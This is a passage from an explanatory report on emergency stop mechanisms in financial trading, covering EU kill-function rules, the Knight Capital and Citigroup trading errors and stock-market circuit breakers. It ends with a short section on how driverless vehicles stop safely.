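An order is an instruction to trade, such as to buy 1,000 shares at no more than €20 each. It waits at a trading venue, such as a stock exchange, until someone accepts its terms, and the firm that sent it can cancel it until then. Once an order executes, the firm has a position. The position is long if the firm owns the shares, and it loses money when the price falls. It is short if the firm has sold shares that it doesn't own and will have to buy later, and it loses money when the price rises. A kill function cancels waiting orders but doesn't close positions, so a firm can keep losing money after it stops trading, much as a reactor keeps producing heat after a scram.

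MiFID II, the European Union's main law on securities markets, treats trading as algorithmic if a computer decides at least one feature of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. According to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, such trading still counts as algorithmic if a trader approves each order, and professional trading without algorithms is now the exception.

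### Any or all unexecuted orders

Article 17 of MiFID II sets general requirements for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Their trading systems must be resilient, keep within limits and not send erroneous orders or otherwise contribute to a disorderly market. The firms must also plan for system failures and notify regulators that they trade this way.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6, has required a kill function since January 2018. Under Article 12, a firm must be able to withdraw "any or all of its unexecuted orders" immediately in an emergency, from every venue it is connected to. This includes orders from its individual traders, trading desks and clients.

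Cancelling only some orders is harder than cancelling all of them, because the firm has to know which orders belong together. Article 12 therefore requires the firm to be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order it has sent to a venue. If one of a firm's 200 algorithms went wrong and the firm lacked these records, it could stop the algorithm only by withdrawing every order, including those that protect the firm against losses. Whoever had to decide might well hesitate. Designers of large factory installations face a similar problem when they divide a plant between several emergency stop buttons.

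Under ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a firm must be able to withdraw all its orders, or any subset, immediately through a "single decision", but it does not need a single button that cancels every order in every type of asset. It can combine procedures and switches to suit its systems. A firm with three trading systems could therefore have three switches, provided that one decision operates all of them without delay. A manager who had to ring three desks in turn would probably be too slow, although ESMA gave no time limit.

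Article 12 covers orders but not the algorithm that sends them. If the algorithm keeps running after the firm has cancelled its orders, it may send new ones. Other articles require the firm to ensure through testing that it can switch an algorithm off in stressed markets where necessary, and to include shutdown arrangements in its continuity plans.

The first chapter of RTS 6, *General Organisational Requirements*, also requires compliance staff to have direct access to the kill function at all times or be in contact with someone who does. The firm must have a written policy on using the kill function, but RTS 6 doesn't specify when the firm must use it. Monitoring staff must take remedial action "where necessary", which can include an orderly withdrawal from the market. Like Britain's 1937 factory law on cut-off devices, RTS 6 is much more definite about the duty to have the capability than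 about any duty to use it.

### Limits, alerts and annual tests

Like the emergency stop on a machine, the kill function is a backup, used when pre-trade controls aren't enough. These controls block orders whose price is outside a set range or whose value or volume is too large, and they limit the number of messages a firm sends to a venue. Cancellations count toward the message limit, so a firm has to make sure the limit doesn't obstruct its kill function. At 1,000 messages a second, cancelling 60,000 waiting orders one at a time takes a minute. A single command that cancels them all would avoid this delay, where the venue offers one.

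RTS 6 also requires an execution throttle, which counts how many times a trading strategy has run. After a set number of repetitions, the throttle disables the trading system until a designated member of staff re-enables it, like a latching trip in a chemical plant.

Both the trader in charge of an algorithm and an independent risk function must monitor it in real time. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event, but no article sets a deadline for the human response. Some firms let clients send orders to a venue under the firm's trading code, which is called direct electronic access. Those orders must pass through the firm's limits, and the firm must be able to stop all orders from a client.

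Once a year, the firm assesses its own compliance in a report that its risk managers write, internal auditors check and senior management approves. The firm must also test whether its controls, including the kill function, can cope with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. These tests must not affect live systems, understandably, since a real mass cancellation would disrupt the firm's trading. But they give only indirect evidence of how fast the firm could withdraw its real orders. The tests on the Deepwater Horizon's blowout preventer showed how much a test can miss when conditions differ from those of an emergency.

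### The venue's own kill function

A firm whose systems have frozen may be unable to cancel anything. Trading venues therefore need a kill function of their own under a companion regulation, RTS 7, which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reproduces in its handbook as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017). Article 18 lists three circumstances in which a venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders:

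- the member asks for it because it is technically unable to delete its own orders;
- the order book contains erroneous duplicate orders;
- the venue's operator or the regulator has initiated a suspension.

More parties can request a suspension. The venue may suspend a member's or a trader's access on its own initiative, or at the request of the member, the regulator or the clearing member, a firm that guarantees the member's trades. The central counterparty, which stands between buyers and sellers until they settle, can also request a suspension if its rules allow it. It is less clear whether the venue can also cancel the waiting orders when a clearing member requested the suspension, since the third circumstance mentions only the operator and the regulator.

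The venue's switch doesn't depend on the member's computers, so a software fault at the firm is unlikely to disable both the firm's switch and the venue's. But the venue's switch affects only orders on that venue. A firm that trades on ten venues and loses control of its systems needs all ten to act, and in the first circumstance someone at the firm has to notice the problem and contact each one.

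Venues must also be able to cancel completed trades if their trading system or their mechanisms for managing volatility malfunction. This requirement does not cover a member's own mistakes, but venues must publish a policy on cancelling trades. The power to halt trading for everyone has separate rules.

### What cancelling leaves behind

Suppose a bank sells a client a contract that pays out if a share index rises. The contract covers €50 million of shares, so a 2% rise costs the bank €1 million. The bank hedges this risk by having an algorithm buy €50 million of the same shares during the day. When the algorithm has bought €20 million, another algorithm at the bank malfunctions and someone cancels all the bank's orders.

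In a second version, the hedging algorithm itself is faulty and buys €120 million before anyone stops it.

| | Hedge completed | Stopped too early | Stopped too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client contract | −€50m | −€50m | −€50m |
| Shares bought | +€50m | +€20m | +€120m |
| Net exposure | 0 | −€30m | +€70m |
| Result if the index rises 2% | 0 | −€0.6m | +€1.4m |
| Result if the index falls 2% | 0 | +€0.6m | −€1.4m |

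The kill function worked in both cases, but both times the bank was left with a risk it didn't want. In the first case, it could have avoided this by cancelling only the other algorithm's orders, which is why it is useful to know which algorithm sent each order. In the second, stopping was right, but the bank now has to sell €70 million of shares. If the sale pushes prices down by an average of 1%, that costs another €0.7 million.

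A bank can therefore reach a safe state only by trading again, possibly with the systems it has just shut down. RTS 6 requires firms to have other ways to manage their outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading.

Stopping an algorithm can also affect other firms. Some algorithms are market makers, which continuously offer to buy and sell the same share. If a large market maker withdraws all its orders, others may find nobody to trade with. MiFID II requires firms that run market-making algorithms to keep offering prices for a specified part of the trading day, except in exceptional circumstances.

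### Knight Capital

American law focuses on checking orders before they reach the market. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, brokers must reject orders that would take them or a customer past a pre-set credit or capital limit, exceed set limits on price or size, or look like duplicates. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker to keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, and to review them every year. The chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. The rule doesn't mention a kill switch or require brokers to be able to cancel orders that have already reached the market.

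The rule had been in effect for about a year when Knight Capital lost control of its order router. Knight, a broker, accounted for roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The account below is from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The router split each customer's order, the parent, into smaller child orders and sent these to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code that reused the flag that had switched Power Peg on. A technician then failed to copy this code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody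 checked the installation.

| Time on 1 August 2012 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | An internal system starts emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sends 97 such messages before the market opens, and nobody acts on them. |
| 9:30 | The market opens. Seven servers work correctly. The eighth runs Power Peg and keeps sending child orders for parents that are already complete. |
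| Around the opening | Senior staff see a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts. |
| Over the next 45 minutes | Staff look for the fault while the router keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven working servers, which then start running Power Peg too. |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops sending the orders. |

The router had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering 397 million shares. This left Knight with long positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during those 45 minutes.

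Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second on average. An alert sent at the five-second limit in RTS 6 would have arrived after about 7,400 trades. The positions grew by roughly $2.5 million a second on average, and the account where they appeared had a limit of $2 million. If Knight had linked that limit to the router, the router would have stopped within about a second at that rate. Instead, staff were supposed to know the limit. The monitoring screen didn't display it, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because one of its trading groups had one for some strategies.

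Cancelling the waiting orders would have done little, because the router would have sent more. Knight needed to disconnect the router, but the SEC found that Knight had no procedure for doing so and had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to do it. The SEC treated these gaps as breaches of the market access rule, so in practice American brokers need some plan for stopping their systems, even though the rule does not explicitly require a kill function.

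Removing the newest software is a reasonable first step when a new release goes wrong. If Knight had disconnected the router first, the mistake would probably have only wasted time. The staff were also slow to trace the positions because the account held trades from several sources, a problem that Europe's attribution rule addresses.

Knight had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect. Its compliance department listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, one desk traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without reviewing its controls as a whole. A European firm's annual self-assessment could miss the same problems if the firm only lists the controls it already has. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement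 action under the rule.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

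The trader checked the total in a field that multiplied the units by the price. The price feed was down and the system had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible. Most were soft blocks, which a trader can override, and the trader overrode them all without scrolling down. The hard blocks, which a trader can't override, removed $248 billion of orders.

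The trader then had to confirm the remaining total, about $196 billion, in a last box, and clicked OK. Shortening the list of warnings might not have been enough, because the trader accepted this single number even though it was more than 3,000 times too large. Further checks removed $7 billion, and the other $189 billion went to an algorithm that was due to sell the shares gradually over the day.

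Within seconds of the start, the algorithm's monitoring system raised 284 alerts about oversized orders. The staff who normally watched for them were on leave, and the desk covering for them didn't escalate the alerts. It consulted newswires and called other trading desks to find out why European shares were falling. A second team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of large British financial firms. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the selling ended.

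Automatic controls did better, suspending 242 orders worth $163 billion while the algorithm was running. The remaining 42 kept selling. At 09:07 the trader noticed that the firm's risk figures were wrong, went back to the order screen and found the error, then cancelled the basket at 09:10:30, "after several attempts".

Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes. At that average pace, it would have sold about $350 million in the three and a half minutes between the trader first suspecting a mistake and the cancellation. Some of that time went on finding the mistake, but cancelling also took several attempts, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to be able to cancel immediately. The regulators fined Citigroup for other failings, mainly in limits, monitoring and testing.

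By the time of the cancellation, all but one of the 284 orders had sold some shares, and Citigroup had sold about $1.34 billion more than the trader intended. Citigroup lost $48 million. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of continental European shares had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close.

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped all of it. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, but the firm did not introduce one in London until 11 days after the error. Another control suspended selling in a stock whose price had moved by 15%. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% in March 2020 because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it afterwards. A 5% threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

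The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that the firm tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. An incident in 2021 had shown that staff could accidentally deactivate some trading controls without anyone noticing for months, a failure similar to that of the level switch at Buncefield. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million, well above its trading loss.

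### Rented algorithms and AI

The crash of May 2022 led ESMA and national regulators to examine pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024. They found that most firms had them, but that practices differed and were not always robust. According to the law firm CMS, an FCA review in Britain of firms that trade with their own money also found that most understood RTS 6 well but that compliance varied significantly.

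ESMA's non-binding briefing of February 2026 addresses several of the faults at Citigroup and Knight. A block that a trader can override does not count as a hard block. Overriding a soft block should take some active input, such as retyping the order. When an algorithm splits a parent order, the firm should check the running total of the child orders against the parent, which would catch a loop like Knight's.

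Many firms use suppliers' algorithms, for which they remain fully responsible under RTS 6. ESMA expects their contracts to give them the "unconditional capacity" to suspend or terminate the trading without the supplier's consent or help. However, ESMA accepts in its briefing that a firm may lack direct control over a supplier's system, and lets the firm meet some technical requirements through the supplier's contractual promises. Because a promise alone can't stop an algorithm, the safest arrangement is probably for the supplier's orders to pass through a connection that the firm can close itself.

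*Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, reports similar problems among brokers. Some relied on suppliers' tools without understanding how the controls worked, or let a trading venue set their financial limits for them.

ESMA says in its briefing that a firm should consider retesting after it changes "kill switch logic", replaces a data feed or retrains a machine-learning component. Without retesting, an error in the kill switch code could stay hidden until an emergency, like the seized valve in a chemical plant. ESMA also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

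Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 deals specifically with AI. Trading algorithms that use AI are currently outside the AI Act's high-risk category, which the EU reviews every year, so the Act's human oversight rule, including its stop button provision, doesn't apply to them. The kill function in RTS 6 is the main stop requirement they face. ESMA wants regulators to check how firms take account of AI in their annual self-assessments, and expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

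Some firms now use AI models to generate trading signals, which a conventional algorithm turns into orders, often with no person in between. ESMA asks firms to consider the risks of such signals when they set their pre-trade limits. The kill function still works, because a firm can cancel an order without understanding why the model generated the signal behind it. Identifying which orders to cancel may be harder. If one model feeds ten algorithms, records that meet Article 12 will show which algorithm sent each order, but not necessarily which signal prompted it. A firm that wants to withdraw only the orders based on a faulty signal would also need to record the signal behind each order.

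## Circuit breakers that halt a whole market

Cancelling one firm's orders helps when that firm is the problem, but there may be no faulty algorithm to find if thousands of investors are selling at once. Exchanges therefore also have circuit breakers, rules that halt or limit trading when prices move beyond a set band. A measured value triggers a circuit breaker, as it does a trip in a chemical plant, so nobody has to decide at the time whether to intervene.

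A market-wide halt stops every firm from trading, including those whose systems are working normally. It also doesn't latch, so trading resumes when a timer runs out. It usually resumes through an auction, in which the exchange collects orders and then executes as many as it can at a single price. The market can reopen without anyone having found out why prices fell.

A halted market is in a safe state only in a limited sense. Prices stop falling because nobody can trade, but investors can't sell what they hold until the halt ends. That can be dangerous for those who borrowed money to buy shares.

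### Three thresholds for the whole American market

US exchanges compare the S&P 500, an index of the shares of 500 large companies, with its closing value on the previous trading day. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) describes the current rule. If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, today's thresholds are as follows.

| Level | Fall | Index value | What happens |
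|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 5,580 | Trading stops for 15 minutes, but only if the fall comes before 3:25 p.m. |
| 2 | 13% | 5,220 | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same time limit |
| 3 | 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day, whatever the time |

Levels 1 and 2 can each stop trading only once a day. If the index recovers after a Level 1 halt and then drops back to 5,580, trading continues unless the index falls to 5,220. A halt covers shares on all American exchanges and related options and futures, because investors could otherwise keep selling elsewhere.

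### Bands around a single share

American exchanges also limit sudden moves in individual shares, under a plan called limit up–limit down. ConvexTrade's glossary entry *Circuit breaker* explains that the plan sets a band around each share's reference price, which is the average price of its trades over the last five minutes. Among shares that cost more than $3, the band is normally 5% on either side for those in the S&P 500 and some funds, and 10% for most others.

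Suppose a large company's shares have traded at an average of $40. Trades can then take place only between $38 and $42. If the lowest offer falls to $38 and the shares offered at that price aren't all bought or withdrawn within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading in it for five minutes and reopens with an auction. A panicked order to sell at $30 can't execute at that price during the 15 seconds, so the band gives some protection even when no pause follows.

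The bands follow the share's recent average price, so they miss a slow fall. If a $40 share loses 40 cents a minute, its price is about $1 below its five-minute average, or roughly 3%. The plan updates the reference price only when the average has changed by at least 1%, which can widen the gap by another percentage point. The price is still inside the 5% band, so the share can fall to $32 in 20 minutes without a pause. A similar fall in the S&P 500 would trigger the thresholds for the whole market, because they stay fixed all day.

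### What EU law requires

Article 48(5) of MiFID II requires each trading venue in the European Union to be able to halt or constrain trading when an instrument's price moves significantly in a short time. Each venue chooses its own threshold, and the EU has no equivalent of the S&P 500 thresholds.

The EU amended the article after the 2022 energy crisis. According to ESMA's *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025), the requirement that venues be able to halt trading now also covers emergencies, and venues must publish the circumstances that lead to a halt and the principles behind their main settings. The amended article also requires that the national regulator be able to step in if a venue does not halt trading despite disorder in the market.

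Member states had to write these changes into national law by 29 September 2025. CMS's *Second ESMA Public Statement on the Application of the MiFID II* notes that not all of them meet such deadlines. The details are in a draft standard, RTS 7a, which would replace RTS 7.

Under the draft, a venue with a continuous order book must use trading halts or price collars, which allow trades only within set boundaries. Its circuit breakers must normally compare prices with both a static reference, such as the price at the last auction, and a dynamic one, such as the last trade. A venue may use just one of these references if it convinces its regulator that this controls volatility adequately. In the United States, the market-wide rule uses a static reference and the bands for single shares use a dynamic one.

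Bond traders objected that prices for many bonds form outside the trading venue, so a large price jump on the venue often does not indicate disorder. ESMA responded by letting venues with other kinds of trading system use other mechanisms if the regulator accepts their reasons.

RTS 7a requires each venue to write down how it sets its thresholds but prescribes no percentages. The method must take into account how easily an instrument trades, how volatile it is and how often the breaker has tripped in previous years. The venue must review the method every year and be able to justify the thresholds to its regulator. It must also test circuit breakers before introducing them and plan for cases where staff must override a setting by hand.

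Venues would have to publish the minimum length of a halt, the reference price they use and the boundaries of a price collar. They could report the exact trigger for a halt only to the regulator. ESMA had also proposed that venues publish information on triggered breakers at least once a year, but it dropped the idea after respondents warned that people might misread the figures or use them to manipulate prices. FIA and FIA EPTA, two associations of futures traders, supported the new standard because it would give traders more information about how venues calibrate their breakers.

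ESMA sent the draft to the European Commission on 10 April 2025, and the Commission had three months to decide. It has apparently not adopted RTS 7a. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, still listed the old RTS 7 as in force in September 2026. Other parts of ESMA's report have advanced, and the rules capping certain trading volumes are now law, as A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulation on volume cap and transparency calculations published in OJ* (2026) reported in June.

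The Commission also postponed 115 financial measures until at least October 2027, calling them non-essential in *De-prioritisation of Level 2 acts in financial services legislation* (2025). Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission deprioritises non-essential Level 2 acts* (2025) lists some of the measures, including another standard from the same ESMA report but not RTS 7a. Until RTS 7a applies, venues must follow RTS 7 and ESMA's existing guidance.

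### Black Monday and the points problem

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by more than 20%. A presidential task force, the Brady Commission, recommended circuit breakers, and American exchanges introduced them in 1988.

*Critical Market Crashes* gives some of the reasons for circuit breakers. A halt gives brokers time to reach their clients, who can send new instructions or more money to cover their losses. It also reminds investors that a market can absorb only so much selling at once. But the paper notes that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict circuit breakers in 1987 and suffered some of the largest losses. That is weak evidence against halts, since those markets might have fallen further without them.

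The first American circuit breakers had thresholds set in Dow points. In 1988 the threshold was 250 points, about 12% of the index. By October 1997 it was 350 points, but the index had more than tripled, so a fall of only 4.5% was enough. On 27 October the Dow reached that threshold at 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped until 3:06. By 3:30 the index had fallen another 200 points, which triggered the second threshold and closed the market early.

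The Dow had taken about five hours to fall the first 350 points. After the halt, it fell about seven times as fast. The halt may have frightened investors, or the selling may have been about to speed up anyway. Prices stabilised the next day. Regulators later replaced the point thresholds with percentage declines of 10%, 20% and 30%.

### Five seconds in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. An investment fund was using an algorithm to sell futures on the S&P 500, contracts whose value follows the index. The algorithm set its pace by recent trading volume and ignored the price, so it sold faster as other traders' panic increased the volume. The futures lost about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41 p.m.

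At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds, a long time for trading computers. Staff of the SEC and the futures regulator, the CFTC, later reported that selling pressure eased during the pause and more buyers came in. The price then steadied and began to recover. The order of events suggests that the pause helped but doesn't prove it.

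The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because the Dow fell by just over 9% at its worst, short of the 10% threshold. Under the rules of the time, even a 10% fall would not have halted trading after 2:30 p.m.

The pause in futures also did little for individual shares. Some buyers had withdrawn altogether, and sell orders executed at whatever prices remained, sometimes a cent a share. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities because their prices were at least 60% away from recent values. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in some shares on its own, but orders could go to other exchanges that hadn't.

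Regulators therefore introduced trading pauses for individual stocks on every exchange that June. In April 2013, limit up–limit down bands began to replace them, and the market-wide thresholds moved to falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500.

### 1,278 halts in one day

The new bands for single securities caused problems of their own on 24 August 2015, when share prices fell sharply at the opening after losses in China. The S&P 500 was down just over 5% at its lowest, too little to trip the market-wide breaker, but the bands triggered 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds.

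Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a collection of shares and themselves trade on an exchange, fared badly. Specialist firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If the fund becomes cheaper, they buy it and sell the holdings. That morning many of the holdings had not opened or were halted, so these firms could not tell what a fund was worth or protect themselves against losses on it, and many stopped buying. Some funds fell by more than 30%, which led to more halts, and each halt made the next fund harder to price.

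Stopping one part of a system can therefore disable what keeps another part stable. Designers of linked factory machines face the same problem. Exchanges afterwards changed how halted securities reopen. Other exchanges now wait for the listing exchange's reopening auction, and the range of prices allowed in that auction widens in steps until buy and sell orders can match.

### Four days in China

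China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, after share prices fell steeply the previous year. A 5% drop in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% drop closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index reached both thresholds, hitting the second seven minutes after trading resumed from the first halt. On 7 January it reached both again, and the session lasted about 30 minutes, half of which was the halt. The authorities suspended the rule that day.

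The two thresholds were close together. After the first halt, a further fall of just 2.1% from the index's level at that point would close the market, whereas in the United States it would take a further 6.5% fall to trigger even a second short halt. Investors who returned after 15 minutes knew they might have only a few minutes left to sell. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024) found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price discovery, the process by which trading brings prices into line with what investors know.

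### March 2020 and since

The American breaker did not trip between 1997 and March 2020. As the pandemic spread, it tripped on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, and on 16 March the index reached the threshold one second after trading began. The index did not go on to fall by 13% on any of the four days.

People disagree about whether these halts were necessary. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that they had worked as intended, and in 2022 the SEC made the rule permanent. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT and a co-author of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, according to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. If he is right, the halts were spurious trips, since buyers and sellers were still finding one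 another and prices were falling quickly because the economic outlook was getting worse.

In April 2025, share prices fell around the world after the United States announced new tariffs. The S&P 500 lost about 6% on 4 April but did not reach the 7% threshold. On 7 April, a circuit breaker in Japan suspended trading in futures on the Nikkei 225 share index for ten minutes.

### The magnet effect

Traders know roughly where a circuit breaker's threshold is and what will happen there. Those who fear being unable to sell may sell early, which can push the price to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. It has no equivalent in a petrol tank, which doesn't fill faster as the level approaches the high-level switch.

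Chen and colleagues built a model to show how it could arise even without panic. One share stands for the whole market and pays a single dividend D at the end of the day. Until then, news changes the dividend that investors expect:

dD = μD dt + σD dZ,

where μ is the expected growth rate, σ measures how strongly news moves the dividend, and Z is a random walk in continuous time. Two groups of investors disagree about the growth rate. The optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more shares. Both groups have logarithmic utility, which means in particular that they never accept a risk of losing everything.

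The market closes for the rest of the day if the price falls to

(1 − α)S₀,

where S₀ is the opening price and α is the permitted fall, such as 0.07.

Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of what the optimists and the pessimists think the share is worth, weighted by each group's wealth. If the optimists value it at $100 and the pessimists at $90, and both groups are equally rich, the price is about $95.

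When the market is about to close, an optimist with borrowed money now risks losing everything, because he won't be able to sell if more bad news arrives. He therefore has to sell shares to pay off his loans, and only the pessimists can buy them. They pay only what they think the shares are worth, so the price falls to $90, however little of the total wealth they own.

A circuit breaker can do more damage when optimists own most of the wealth. If the pessimists owned only a tenth of it, the price without a breaker would be about $99, and the drop to $90 would be larger.

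The optimists know this in advance, so they start to reduce their borrowing before the price reaches the threshold. Each piece of bad news then moves the price further than it otherwise would. The model predicts lower prices, greater volatility and a higher chance of reaching the threshold. The increase in that chance is tiny when the price is far from the threshold and grows as the price gets closer. It disappears when the price is about to reach the threshold, because the price would almost certainly have got there anyway.

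The breaker also helps in the model by making an extremely large gap between the day's highest and lowest prices less likely. But the model leaves out panic and poor information, the main problems halts are supposed to solve, so it measures their harms better than their benefits. It also closes the market for the rest of the day, which is closer to the American 20% rule than to a 15-minute pause. In the published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. It can help when many of them are trading on mistaken beliefs.

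### Evidence on both sides

Market-wide halts are too rare for much direct study, so Chen and his co-authors examined trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, measuring throughout how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the market approached the threshold, volatility and trading volume rose, and large falls became more likely relative to large rises. Vereckey reports that the increase in volatility also accelerated close to the threshold, as the model predicts. This is reasonable support for the magnet effect, but markets tend to become more volatile when they fall, with or without a circuit breaker, and it is difficult to separate that tendency from the magnet effect with so few days near the threshold.

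*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found the opposite. As prices approached the limits, trading became less aggressive and volatility declined. Before halts that followed a fall, prices even began to rise again. The result held whether or not traders knew the exact limits, and at different levels of high-frequency trading, in which computers trade within fractions of a second.

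The two findings may be compatible. Investors have little reason to sell at a bad price before a halt if they expect it to be short and followed by an auction, but they have more reason if they might be unable to sell until the next day. China's second threshold closed the market for the day, and the rush to sell before that halt was obvious.

*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares a falling market with a bank run, in which people withdraw money mainly because they expect others to do so. In theory, a halt could stop such a run by giving investors time to see that nothing fundamental has changed. But the fear of being last to sell could start the run earlier. Chen and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work by Bernardo and Welch in which fear of future trouble has this effect.

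In the computer simulation in *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023), halts prevented large price swings caused by erroneous orders. The simulated errors lasted for a fixed time, which kept running during the halt, so fewer faulty orders reached the market. A real halt would help in the same way if the firm sending the orders used the time to switch off its algorithm. At Knight Capital, where staff spent 45 minutes looking for the fault, a pause of a few minutes might only have delayed the losses.

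### Choosing a threshold that people will try to beat

Vereckey reports Chen's advice to set the threshold in relation to a market's normal volatility. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If an index follows a random walk during the day, the chance that it touches a threshold b below yesterday's close is

2Φ(−b/σ),

where σ is now the standard deviation of the index's daily moves and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1%, the index would practically never fall by 7%. With σ = 3%, it would reach −7% about once in 50 trading days and −5% about once in ten. The same rule can thus be a rare emergency measure in a calm market and a regular interruption in a turbulent one.

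Real markets have more extreme days than this formula allows for, and it ignores the magnet effect, which Chen and colleagues warn about in particular. A regulator who uses prices from a time without a breaker will underestimate how often a threshold would trip, because traders then had no halt to anticipate, and may set the threshold too tight. A chemical engineer can choose a trip limit from old records of tank levels without this problem.

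Regulators could also change what triggers the halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* also finds a magnet effect in a mathematical model, but the effect is weaker when volatility trips the breaker instead of price. Chen would like regulators to look for more direct signs of disorder, such as buyers disappearing. Such a rule could have let trading continue in March 2020, but it would be harder to write down in advance. If officials had to judge whether the market was disorderly, a halt might also take longer than it does with a price trigger.

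Clapham's results suggest that keeping the threshold secret makes little difference for the kind of halt he studied, even though traders can't rush to beat a limit they don't know. RTS 7a would allow such secrecy, but firms need to know the rules to program their systems for a halt. *Breaking news*, a 2026 study of S&P 500 futures, describes a similar trade-off. It finds that prices mostly overshoot when important news arrives, but argues that simple, transparent halt rules can distort trading by preventing prices from reflecting the news straight away.

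## Remote supervisors of driverless vehicles in Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan

Unlike a halted market, a stopped driverless car can block a road, and stopping in some places is more dangerous than driving on. Someone, often working in an office across town, then has to get the car moving again or have it collected. Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan have each passed laws on this. All three rely on the vehicle to stop by itself, and they differ mainly in what they require of its remote supervisors.

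The laws mainly target Level 4 vehicles, as defined on the 0-to-5 driving automation scale of SAE International, an engineers' association. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself under set conditions, such as within one mapped district, and needs nobody to take over when it reaches its limits. At Level 3, a driver must be ready to take over when the car signals.

### Stopping without help

The minimal risk condition is the stable, usually stationary state that a driverless vehicle must reach when it cannot continue. Section 1d of Germany's Road Traffic Act defines it, in wording that a committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, proposed in 2021. Under this definition, the vehicle stops at the safest possible place and switches on its hazard lights, with due regard to the traffic, to ensure the greatest possible safety for passengers, other road users and third parties.

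The vehicle has to stop on its own because a remote supervisor is too slow and may be out of reach. At 50 km/h a car covers almost 14 metres a second, so it travels about 70 metres if the supervisor needs five seconds to read an alert, understand the camera picture and send an order. The alert may also never arrive, because the data link may be down, which is one of the most common reasons to stop.

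A driverless car stops if it loses its link to the remote supervisor, just as a New York subway train stopped if the driver let go of the dead-man's handle. But a car that loses power can't reach a safe place, because it needs working sensors, steering and brakes to get there. It is therefore only partly fail-safe, like the blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon, and its designers have to provide backups for the last few hundred metres.

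"Safest possible" also leaves a choice between stopping at once and driving on to a better place to stop. If the cause is a defect in the vehicle, German rules allow it to drive on only at walking pace with its hazard lights flashing. At 6 km/h, the vehicle would take a minute to reach a lay-by 100 metres ahead, obstructing traffic and moving with a known fault all the way. If it stopped in the lane instead, it would obstruct traffic until somebody collected it.

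### Germany's technical supervisor

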